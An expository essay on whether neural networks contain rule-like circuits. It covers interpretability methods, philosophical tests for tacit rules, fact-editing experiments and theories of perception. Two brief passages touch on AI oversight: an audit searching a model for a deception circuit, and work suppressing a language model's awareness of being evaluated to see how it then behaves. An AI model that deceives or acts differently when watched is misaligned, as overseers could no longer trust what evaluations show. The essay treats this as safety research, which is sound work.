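# Whether mechanistic interpretability should expect rule-like circuits in neural networks

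## How a neural network could contain a rule

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the computations inside it. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the steps by which it turns an input into an output. Training produces a very large collection of numbers, and researchers have to work out what those numbers do. Many researchers expect to find something like a program in them, with a few reusable steps that a person could write down and check. Others expect patterns of activation across thousands of units that behave lawfully but don't follow any rule short enough to state. The answer may differ between networks, and judging the evidence requires some knowledge of what a network consists of.

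### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which other units take as input. In the oldest design, the function outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Many later networks use a function called ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

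*Perceptrons*, a set of university lecture notes by Greenwald and Ewing (2026), describes a unit with two inputs, a weight of 1 on each and a threshold of 1.5. Each input is either 0 or 1, so there are only four cases to check.

| Inputs | Weighted sum | Output at threshold 1.5 | Output at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

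At a threshold of 1.5, the unit computes the logical function AND exactly, but it contains only three numbers, with no stored statement of AND to look up. Nothing about the number 1.5 is inherently conjunctive. With the same weights and a threshold of 0.5, the unit computes OR. The unit conforms to the rule, and its weights carry the rule out, but the rule is not explicit in the way a line of stored code is.

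Training can find such numbers unaided. The procedure that Greenwald and Ewing describe changes each weight by the product of a small learning rate, the error (the correct output minus the actual one) and the input on that weight. It treats the threshold as one more weight, on an extra input fixed at −1. For example, the OR unit can be trained on examples of AND with a learning rate of 0.25. For the inputs 1, 0 it outputs 1 when the correct answer is 0, so the first weight drops to 0.75 and the threshold rises to 0.75. It makes the same mistake for 0, 1, so the second weight drops to 0.75 and the threshold rises to 1. After these two corrections, the unit computes AND correctly for all four pairs of inputs, although the procedure itself doesn't refer to AND or OR. The trained unit computes the same function as the textbook AND unit but has different numbers, so a researcher who wants the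 rule has to consider the function the unit computes, not just its particular weights.

A single unit cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is 1. Each weight would have to reach the threshold alone, while their sum fell short of it. The threshold must also be above zero to keep the output at 0 when both inputs are 0, and no weights satisfy all these conditions. Three units can compute XOR if one computes OR, another computes AND, and the third subtracts the AND activation from the OR activation and outputs 1 if the difference reaches 0.5. Larger networks stack many layers of units in this way and learn by gradient descent. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error, and the training program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

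### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added, so a researcher can separate the sum into its parts and measure what each component contributed.

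Two kinds of layer add to the stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, using ordinary units like those above. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate attention with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". One part of an attention head determines which earlier position to draw on, here that of "Sally". Another part determines what information to carry over, and the model predicts "Sally" next. MLP layers have proved much harder to understand. Elhage and Nanda's group left them out of the small models it analysed, partly because it had made so little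 progress in understanding them.

### Features, circuits and interventions

The activations of a layer define a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a positive tone in a sentence. The network often represents a feature as a direction in that space, which is a weighted combination of units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" both for the property and for the internal state that represents it, which philosophers distinguish as content and vehicle. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards the last, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (another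 word for a unit). They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

Neural networks often use a distributed representation, in which a feature is represented by a pattern over many units instead of having a unit to itself, and each unit takes part in many patterns. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out the programme of looking for circuits, describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons quickly make tracing difficult, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections.

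Superposition is a proposed explanation for mixed neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. Elhage and Hume's group trained a very small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. Thresholds can filter out that much interference if few features are active at once. It is less certain that superposition explains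 the mixed neurons of large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes it as a hypothesis there.

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a given behaviour. The three units that compute XOR form a circuit. The "Aunt Sally" prediction also depends on a circuit, because a head that searched only for an earlier "Aunt" would find that word rather than the one after it. Barez and colleagues explain that in a small transformer, an earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each position, and a later head uses that information to find the position that followed the previous "Aunt".

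To test a proposed circuit, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and check whether the behaviour remains. For example, setting the OR unit in the XOR network to zero prevents the network from ever outputting 1. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation with the one it had on another input. The XOR network outputs 0 on the input 1, 1, but giving its AND unit the activation it had on 1, 0 changes the output to 1. This shows that the AND unit accounts for the difference in output between those two inputs. It doesn't establish what rule, if any, the whole network carries out, and how far to trust such tests in large models is a separate dispute.

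### Two expectations

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, makes three claims that it calls speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The essay was influential because it took the second claim so literally. Olah and colleagues had expected a mess, but they reported that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights".

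"Zoom In" gives the example of a dog-head circuit in InceptionV1, a vision model that has to tell many breeds of dog apart. Over several layers, the model keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to a head facing either way. A person could write this as a procedure: detect the two cases separately, then accept whichever is present. Training did not settle on a cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, which would also have ignored the head's direction, though "Zoom In" mentions more direct routes to the later detectors as well. This supports the expectation of rule-like circuits, but the evidence comes from a handful of circuits in one vision model, chosen because they were legible. Even in the curve detectors, the paper's most carefully studied case, many smaller weights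 had no known role, and "Zoom In" describes the evidence for its third claim as anecdotal.

In December 2021, nearly two years later, Elhage and Nanda's group applied the idea to language models, comparing the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison helps explain the work involved but is misleading about the prospects of success, because a compiled program was made from source code and a trained network was not. Whether a network contains anything similar to recover is in dispute. Sawant and Krejčí still describe the field's goal as turning learned parameters into algorithms and pseudocode that people can read.

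The rival expectation starts from the fact that every network obeys exact laws at the level of its units, since each activation follows from the weights and the inputs by arithmetic. But that description is as long as the network itself, and nothing guarantees a shorter one at the level of the task, in terms of dogs or grammar or sums. Greenwald and Ewing recall that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any Boolean function, meaning any assignment of yes or no to each combination of yes-or-no inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 such functions. Short descriptions are far less numerous. In any fixed notation, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than its full table of answers. A network can therefore compute a function exactly even when no rule much shorter than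 the table exists.

Training does not pick functions at random, and people train networks on tasks that have some regularity. The counting argument shows only that being a network is no reason to expect a rule, so any reason has to come from the task, the architecture or the training. Williams and colleagues describe a possible intermediate case, in which a model's output is often the result of "a complex web of small routines" that have proved useful across tasks. They also doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a proposed one by how well it supports prediction and intervention. On that view, a short rule can be a good description of a network at one level even if the units at a lower level don't resemble it.

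Six years after *Zoom In*, the programme has produced many circuits but no complete account of a large model. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Those who expect rules can attribute the remainder to machinery that nobody has traced yet, such as backup pathways and the handling of rare cases. Sceptics can say that the circuit is the part of a sprawling computation that happened to look tidy. A change in the methods seems more informative than this figure. Earlier work looked for one circuit per task and tested it over a set of examples, while some newer methods trace a circuit for a single prompt, because the relevant computation can vary greatly between prompts. A collection of single-prompt circuits falls short of an algorithm unless somebody shows that the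 same few steps recur in all of them.

Researchers also disagree about what to aim for. Barez and colleagues call the attempt to reverse-engineer models completely "ambitious interpretability". Its supporters argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures, though Barez and colleagues report that one of them, Leo Gao, accepts that current tools fall far short. Researchers who practice "pragmatic interpretability" do not require a full explanation and use whatever works on tasks relevant to safety. In one example from their survey, researchers found a direction in the activations of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they could use to suppress its awareness of being evaluated and observe how it then behaved. They did not need to know how the model computed that awareness.

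Knowing the rule is unnecessary for some purposes, but it matters most for prediction. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical answers on every test while one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. Elhage and Nanda's small transformers show how differently two mechanisms can extend to new cases. A model with one attention layer amounts to a large table of word statistics, which records how much an earlier word A and the present word B raise the chance that C comes next. Reading a thousand entries of that table gives little basis for predicting the next one. A model with two layers can also find the previous occurrence of the present word and copy the word that followed it. This rule isn't tied to particular words, so someone who has established that the model follows it can predict what the model will do with a name that appears in no training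 text.

The same difference affects what a team can conclude from a safety audit. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that finds no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations. If the model's behaviour depends on many separate heuristics, this result provides little evidence about the other 70%, and the team has to check all the remaining heuristics. If the team could show that a short rule accounted for all of the relevant behaviour, it could stop early.

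## Tests for a rule that is never written down

Researchers need a criterion for having a rule before they can show that a short rule accounts for a model's behaviour. Philosophers were working on such a criterion decades before anyone examined a language model. They were mostly thinking of human speakers, who follow grammatical rules they can't state.

The weakest claim is conformity, which means that the inputs and outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If every cat in the pictures has pointy ears and slitted pupils, and every dog has floppy ears and round pupils, the network conforms equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could separate the two rules, but the network's answer would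 still be evidence only about its behaviour. The strongest claim is that the system has an explicit rule, which it stores, looks up and applies. A question-answering program does this when it retrieves the line "Paris is the capital of France" from a database. An instantiated rule falls between the two. The weights and activations carry it out, but no part of the network reads it. The philosopher Gary Hatfield uses "rule instantiation" for much the same idea in his work on perception.

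The AND unit with a threshold of 1.5 is an easy case because anyone can check how its three numbers produce all four answers. In a large network, it is much harder to tell whether the network implements a rule or its outputs merely conform to one.

### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this difficulty in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's view that speakers tacitly know a grammar. Two grammars can generate exactly the same sentences by different rules. Quine asked what could make it true that one of them guides a speaker while the other merely fits what she says, if she can state neither. Recording more of her sentences won't help, since both grammars allow them all.

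Gareth Evans, another philosopher, answered with the example of a tiny language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one predicate to one name, which gives 100 sentences. One theory of their meaning has 100 axioms, one for each sentence, such as "'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald" and "'Ga' is true if and only if John is happy". A rival theory has 20 axioms, one for each word, plus a general principle that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for. The meaning of "Fa" follows from this principle and the axioms that "a" stands for John and "F" applies to bald things. The two theories agree on all 100 sentences.

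Evans thought they nevertheless describe different speakers, one with 100 separate dispositions and one with 20 that combine. Martin Davies turned this idea into a general test in several papers, including *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989). On his account, the causal structure inside the speaker has to mirror the structure of the derivations in the theory. All ten derivations about John use the axiom for "a", so a speaker tacitly knows that axiom only if a single internal state helps explain her understanding of all ten sentences that contain "a". Davies called such a state a causal common factor. The speaker doesn't need to have the axiom written out in any inner notation.

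Quine's problem then has an answer, because the two speakers react differently to interventions even though they agree on every sentence beforehand.

| Change | Speaker with a state for each word | Speaker with a state for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to one state | She loses the ten sentences that contain the word | She loses one sentence |
| Switching one state from John to Harry | All ten sentences with "a" now concern Harry | One sentence now concerns Harry |
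| Learning what a new name stands for from one sentence | She understands ten new sentences | She understands one new sentence |

Damage is the least reliable of these tests. Suppose that the speaker with 100 states keeps them in ten clusters, one for each name. If one cluster were destroyed, she would lose ten sentences even though they never shared a state, and only a finer intervention would show that their states were separate. If she went deaf, she would lose all 100, although hearing isn't knowledge of any axiom. Switching "a" from John to Harry is more informative because the theory predicts how the ten sentences containing "a" should change, and the other 90 should stay the same.

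A speaker who consulted an explicit list of 20 axioms would also pass. The test separates mere conformity from the stronger grades, but it doesn't separate an instantiated rule from an explicit one. Budding considers one distinction on which a rule counts as explicit if an observer could in principle describe it. By that standard, almost every successful circuit study would count as a discovery of explicit rules. It seems better to call a rule explicit only when the system itself looks it up, because that depends on the mechanism and not the observer.

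### Networks that pass only approximately

Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could strictly pass the test. A single state for "a" can play the same role in ten sentences only if something about the input reliably engages it, so the inputs must share some physical property. Davies called this a syntactic property, though the term here has nothing to do with grammar. But the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who defended connectionist networks, had pointed out that their patterns of activation shift with context. In Budding's version of Smolensky's example, "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee".

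In Evans's language, this would mean that the pattern for "a" in "Fa" overlaps with the one in "Ga" without matching it, and that both overlap with the patterns for other names. Damage to a few units would then disturb the ten "a" sentences unevenly, and some of the other 90 slightly. The theory with 20 axioms would be roughly true of the network, with exceptions that the theory couldn't explain. Connectionists called such generalisations soft laws. Davies concluded that attributions of tacit knowledge to such networks are only approximately true. He argued that this is a problem for connectionist accounts of human thought if human thought is strictly systematic in its causes.

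The philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's criterion groups distributed networks with lookup tables. A table of 100 entries has no causal common factor for "a", and on a strict reading a distributed network has none either. But the two are very different, and an example from *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) helps show why. The paper imagines minds whose language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language, and a mind with the list would behave perfectly systematically. But nothing in the list explains why it has all four sentences, and deleting bRa would leave the other three untouched. Unlike a bare list, a network trained on three of the sentences might handle the fourth because of what it had learned from the others, even if it had no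 clean component for "a".

Schröder proposed a modified version of causal systematicity, which he connected with the idea that one physical base can have several dispositions. For instance, the structure of a pane of glass makes it both fragile and transparent, and no part of the glass accounts only for its fragility. A single set of weights might similarly support many rule-like dispositions, whereas each entry in a lookup table has its own base. Schröder also held that an implicit rule could be psychologically real without being causally effective by itself.

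Under his amendment, distributed networks are no longer likened to tables, but the test is harder to apply. If every weight contributes to every rule, researchers can't find out which rules a network has by damaging a few weights. They can still learn some of this by intervening on a direction in the activations, which may be a clean common factor even though it spans thousands of units.

### Budding's case for transformers

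Budding argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, and she divides his test into three constraints. Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to represent something, which sentences do. Causal systematicity requires causal common factors. Syntactic structure requires the inputs to share a property that engages those factors. Budding weakens this third constraint, requiring only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together in the model's vector space, so that the model tends to process them in the same way.

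Budding may be conceding more than she needs to about single words. A transformer gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector, apart from any information about position, so "coffee" has a constant mark at the input, and context alters it only in later layers. Paraphrases that use different words are harder, because there the test has to rely on closeness, which is a matter of degree. Budding's weaker constraint therefore supports the view that meeting the test approximately is good enough, and it doesn't refute Davies's claim that networks do so.

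Her main evidence comes from experiments on editing facts, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first corrupted a model's activations until it stopped completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. MLP layers in the middle of the model mattered most. Meng's group treated such a layer as a memory in which a key retrieves a value. The key *k* is the activation at the last token of the subject, here "Tower", and the layer's weight matrix *W* turns it into the value *Wk*. Their editing method, ROME, searches for a new value *v\** that makes the model answer "Rome", and then changes the weights so that *k* produces *v\**. The simplest change that does this is

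W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

With the new weights, *k* gives exactly *v\**. For any other activation *k′*, the output changes by the same vector, *v\* − Wk*, multiplied by (k·k′)/(k·k). The output therefore stays the same for an activation at right angles to *k* and changes by almost the full vector for one very similar to *k*. ROME uses a more elaborate formula that also limits changes to the outputs for other keys.

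If the model had memorised each sentence separately, an edit based on one prompt should change only the answer to that prompt. Meng's group found that edits usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts alone. In one case they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and it then wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Budding thinks the edited MLP layer functions as a kind of causal common factor, and she calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. She is cautious partly because Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits where tracing had located the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model normally stores the fact.

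### Whether edited facts carry over

Paraphrases test only part of what Davies's criterion requires. In these models, no position can draw on later ones, so the activation at "Tower" is identical in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is made of", and the edit replaces the value in both. Whether the model still completes the second sentence with "iron" depends on how much other information about the tower *v\** preserves.

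*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once. When asked a different question about the same subject, three edited models rated the inserted answer above the correct one in 70–75% of cases, compared with 2–6% for the unedited models. The same question about a different subject produced the error in 18–21% of cases, not far above the 10–16% without an edit. So the edit worked more like a rule to say "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up than like a stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

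That partly resembles intervening on the state for a name in Evans's language, since it disturbs many sentences about one thing. But if the edit had switched the model's state for the Eiffel Tower to its state for the Colosseum, the model should answer each question as it would for the Colosseum, giving Rome as the location and stone as the material. No theory with an axiom for each word predicts "Rome" as the answer to every question.

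Negation produces a similar failure. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to answer "English" instead of "French" for the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the researchers used the negated sentence for the edit instead, the models still answered "English", whether or not the test prompt contained "not". All nine editing methods failed on negated prompts across four datasets, and their scores fell substantially when the models had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

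The editing tools cause some of the leakage. Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT's usual settings push the edited activations far outside their normal range. Lowering the learning rate used to find those activations from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the leakage more than a purpose-built improvement to MEMIT did. An edit that leaks may therefore be weak evidence of how the unedited model separates its facts.

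A more serious problem for Budding's argument is that an edit may not touch the original fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask to undo many different edits by setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They used 3,000 edits for training and tested the mask on 1,700 others involving the same ten kinds of relation. Removing between 4.5% and 15% of the layer's weights made the models prefer the old answer again in 68–82% of the new cases. A mask that small can't store 1,700 old answers, so the models must still have had them. Holmov and colleagues concluded that ROME and MEMIT write an exaggerated signal that later attention layers pick up, which suppresses the old fact without overwriting it. If so, the edit shows that a researcher can control the answer from this layer, but not that the layer holds the common factor behind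 the original answer.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. It counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before a successful edit. After an edit that gave the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should name that sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson" or the founder of Paisley Park Records, but Prince's mother should stay the same. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, which supports Budding's weaker constraint, since different words led to the same edited state. For ROME on GPT-2, however, accuracy was only about 27% on logical consequences, 38% on questions that combined the new fact with another one, and 38% on facts that should not have changed.

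These failures don't all count equally against a causal common factor. A database that lists Prince's siblings and his sibling's siblings on separate lines would also give inconsistent answers after an edit to one line, even though it states each fact explicitly. When an edit doesn't carry over to the facts that follow from it, that is evidence against a general rule connecting them, such as the rule that siblinghood is symmetric. Damage to facts that should have stayed the same bears directly on Davies's test. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) studied when edits spread and found that the best indicator was how similarly two facts depend on the model's weights. Its analysis predicts that an edit can strengthen a logically unrelated or even contradictory fact if the model stores that fact in a similar place to the edited one.

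The models can often draw the right consequences from a new fact when it appears in the text they are processing. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", which beat ROME by 29 points on the model LLaMA. Newer chat models can write out the fact themselves. When Ye and colleagues put two-step questions to edited models in an ordinary chat format, the models edited with ROME scored 55–66 out of 100 for using the new fact correctly, compared with 3–6 for unedited models. In about 81% of the correct answers from one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, the model stated the edited fact first and then reasoned from it. Once the fact is written out, even a crude link from the subject to the new answer is enough to start this reasoning.

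The fact-editing results therefore support part of Budding's case. Different wordings, and even different names, lead to a shared state, so the models do more than store separate sentences. The evidence that each fact has its own common factor is much weaker, and a fact about one tower is in any case a very narrow rule.

### Reading a circuit study

The same considerations apply to any claim that a circuit carries out a rule:

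1. Write down the proposed rule and a rival that gives the same outputs on the inputs in the study. If no result separates them, the study has shown only conformity.
2. Check whether one intervention affects the full range of cases under the rule, including wordings and examples that played no part in finding the circuit.
3. Look at neighbouring cases that should stay the same, such as what the Eiffel Tower is made of.
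4. Give more weight to an intervention that produces the specific new answer the rule predicts than to one that only breaks the behaviour.
5. Find out whether a finer intervention splits the supposed common factor into separate entries.
6. Consider whether the intervention changed the mechanism that the model normally uses or overrode it from somewhere else.
7. Read the exceptions, and check whether the researchers looked for a different circuit that would pass the same tests, since there may be several.

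## Perception without inference, in philosophy and in image networks

Vision is a good place to look for instantiated rules, because some of its rules are simple and theorists have argued for centuries about whether anything in the perceiver applies them. The standard example is size at a distance. A person 1.8 metres tall fills an angle of about 10.3 degrees at the eye from 10 metres away and about 5.2 degrees from 20 metres, yet she doesn't seem to shrink by half as she walks away. Visual angle can't fix perceived size alone, since a child nearby and an adult further off may fill the same angle. Distance has to come in as well. For small angles, measured in radians, the geometry gives

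size ≈ distance × visual angle

Perceived size follows much the same formula, with perceived distance in place of real distance. Psychologists call this Emmert's law. Human vision therefore conforms to a rule, at least roughly, but theorists disagree about what makes it conform.

### Unconscious inference

According to one long tradition, the perceiver works out an object's size by reasoning too fast to notice. *Perception as Unconscious Inference* (Hatfield, 2001) describes an early and detailed version by Alhazen, who wrote in about 1030. Alhazen thought that the eye registers only light, colour and direction, and that a faculty of judgement combines the visual angle with the distance. He compared this to hearing somebody exclaim "How effective this sword is!" The listener understands at once that the sword is sharp, without putting into words the premise that all effective swords are sharp.

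Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, gave the theory its modern form and its name. He held that perceivers learn their premises by moving around and touching things. They might learn, for example, that light falling on the right side of the retina comes from the left. But he also thought such inferences work by the association of ideas, so on his account perceivers don't need premises in the form of sentences.

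In 1983 the psychologist Irvin Rock took the comparison with logic further. He proposed that the visual system describes what reaches the eye in an inner language and deduces conclusions from general rules. For the walking person, one premise would be the law that relates size to distance and angle, another would give her present distance and angle, and the conclusion would be that she is 1.8 metres tall. Rock called such laws "unconsciously known rules" (quoted in Ludwig and Munroe, 2020, *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*). The visual system would store these rules explicitly and apply them.

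Illusions seem to support him. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a drawing of railway tracks that converge towards the top, and the upper bar looks longer. The converging tracks make the upper bar seem further away, and an object that spans the same visual angle at a greater distance must be larger. This rule predicts the direction of the error. But any mechanism that combines angle with perceived distance in roughly the right way would make the same error, whether or not it used a stored law of optics.

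Illusions also persist after the viewer knows about them. In the Gelb effect, a black disc looks white when a spotlight falls on it alone in a dark room. The illusion disappears when someone puts white paper in the beam and returns as soon as they take it away, even though the viewer now knows the disc is black. Rock concluded that perceptual reasoning is cut off from ordinary reasoning, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly held that perception takes place in separate modules.

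### Hatfield's three problems and his alternative

This separation makes Hatfield's first objection, the cognitive machinery problem, harder to answer. Something has to hold the premises and derive the conclusions. Alhazen could assign that work to the faculty that makes all other judgements, but Rock and Fodor need separate machinery for vision, with its own language and rules of derivation.

Hatfield's sophisticated content problem concerns what the premises are about. George Berkeley complained in 1709 that people who know no optics never think of the lines and angles from which they supposedly reason. The problem is worse for colour. At each wavelength, the light that reaches the eye is the product of the illumination and the surface's reflectance, the share of light it sends back. A product of 0.4 could come from a surface with reflectance 0.5 under a light of strength 0.8, or from one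 with reflectance 0.8 under a light of strength 0.5. Laurence Maloney and Brian Wandell showed in 1986 that a system can approximately separate illumination from reflectance if natural lights and surfaces vary in only a few basic ways. They described the task as "estimating the surface reflectance functions of objects". Taken literally, this description implies that early vision has a concept that physicists developed only after Newton, although human colour vision is hundreds of thousands of years old.

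The phenomenal experience problem is that an inference ends in something like a sentence, whereas seeing a table is more like having a picture of it. Rock accepted that the outcome is a percept, but he didn't explain how descriptions in an inner language could produce one.

Hatfield proposes instead that a network can process information in accordance with a rule that no part of it represents. A stimulus activates the input units, activity spreads through the connections, and the network settles into a state that the rule would predict. He argues that evolution could have shaped such connections for basic sensory processes, which would work without concepts or an inner description of the scene.

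A simple hypothetical unit could do this for perceived size. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so the unit could take the logarithms of distance and angle as inputs and add them with a weight of 1 on each. At 10 metres and 0.18 radians, the sum is 1 − 0.745 = 0.255. At 20 metres and 0.09 radians, it is 1.301 − 1.046 = 0.255. Both sums are the logarithm of 1.8, the perceived size in metres. Like the AND unit, this unit computes its rule, Emmert's law, without storing a statement of it.

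The unit would also pass Davies's test for tacit knowledge, which requires one internal state to explain all the cases the rule covers. Lowering the weight on distance to 0.9 would make every object seem to shrink by about 7% each time its distance doubled. In a lookup table of sizes, changing one entry would affect only one combination of distance and angle.

Hatfield's alternative avoids the sophisticated content problem for basic perception, but it faces its own versions of the other two problems, since it must specify the machinery and explain how activity in a network gives rise to experience. He treats the choice between the theories as an empirical question. His firmest conclusion is that neither a rule that describes perception nor a clever result is enough to show that inference occurs.

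### Gibson and his critics

The American psychologist James J. Gibson rejected the idea that perceivers have to combine poor data with stored knowledge. He argued that the structure of the light at the eye carries information about the surfaces it came from, so the perceiver can pick up that information directly. In *The Psychology of Representation*, an informal memo he circulated, he attributed the idea he rejected to the mistake of treating this light as only a collection of coloured points. Such points would carry no information about the surfaces, so something inside the perceiver would have to supply it.

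For example, on level ground, the horizon crosses every upright object at the height of the observer's eyes. If the bottom third of a pole lies below the horizon, the pole is three times the observer's eye height, or 4.8 metres if that height is 1.6 metres. As the pole recedes, both parts of its image shrink in proportion, so the ratio stays the same. Gibson called such a property an invariant. An observer who responds to the ratio can see the pole's size without first finding its distance, so the calculation that Rock described may be unnecessary.

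Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, objected that this theory is empty unless Gibson restricts what can count as an invariant and what can count as pickup. Without restrictions, one could say that people recognise shoes by picking up the property of being a shoe, or that the art historian Bernard Berenson recognised genuine Leonardos by picking up the property of being a genuine Leonardo. Of the restrictions Fodor and Pylyshyn tried on Gibson's behalf, the most promising limited pickup to properties that laws of nature connect with the structure of light. Surface texture might qualify, but edibility presumably doesn't, and Gibson wanted people to perceive edibility directly. If people detect only a thing's shape, colour and texture, they have to get from those to its edibility, and Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no way to do so except by inference.

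Mistakes made the difficulty worse for Gibson. Someone who takes a poisonous mushroom to be edible can't have picked up its edibility, because the mushroom isn't edible. An inference theory can attribute the mistake to a generalisation that usually holds but fails in this case.

Turvey, Shaw and colleagues replied on Gibson's behalf by defending ecological laws. Fodor and Pylyshyn had granted that an animal could directly perceive what an object offers it if such laws connected what the object offers to light, so the two sides disagreed about which laws exist. The horizon ratio is a plausible case, although it gives the wrong size on a slope. A law connecting shoes to light is much less plausible.

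Both sides assumed that perceptual knowledge has to come from either direct pickup or inference. Hatfield's networks don't fit either account well. They may need many intermediate steps, so their processing is not direct in Gibson's sense, but none of those steps needs to be a premise. They can also make mistakes without any inference failing. In the Ponzo illusion, for example, the size unit would output the wrong size if its distance input responded to the converging tracks.

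The shoe argument still applies to mechanistic interpretability. If a researcher finds a neuron that responds to dogs and explains the model's recognition of dogs by calling the neuron a dog detector, that is the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn ridiculed. The explanation becomes informative when the researcher traces how simpler properties of the image activate the neuron.

### Bayesian theories and Orlandi's answer

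Since the 1990s, many psychologists have restated unconscious inference in terms of probability. On their theory, the visual system gives each hypothesis about the scene a prior probability. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that such a scene would produce the light reaching the eye. Rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior probabilities, and the most probable hypothesis usually determines what the person sees.

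Orlandi's *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* discusses a picture of shaded discs that most people see as bumps lit from above. Hollows lit from below would produce the same picture, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior odds are the same as the prior odds. If bumps lit from above were four times as probable beforehand as hollows lit from below, for example, their posterior probability would be 0.8. Further cues that were eight times as likely with hollows as with bumps would reverse the answer, changing the odds to 4 to 8 and lowering the probability of bumps to a third.

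Orlandi doubts that this explains how people come to see one scene when many are possible. Before the visual system can compare bumps with hollows, something has to select those two hypotheses from an unlimited number, and a prior about overhead light is too general to do it. Orlandi answers that the incoming light selects them, because in this world such a pattern usually comes from bumps or hollows. But if the light can narrow an unlimited number of hypotheses to two, it might also narrow them to one. A programme called natural scene statistics studies these regularities by measuring large collections of photographs. In such images, bright surroundings tend to go with bright targets, which helps explain why a grey patch looks darker against a light background than against a dark one.

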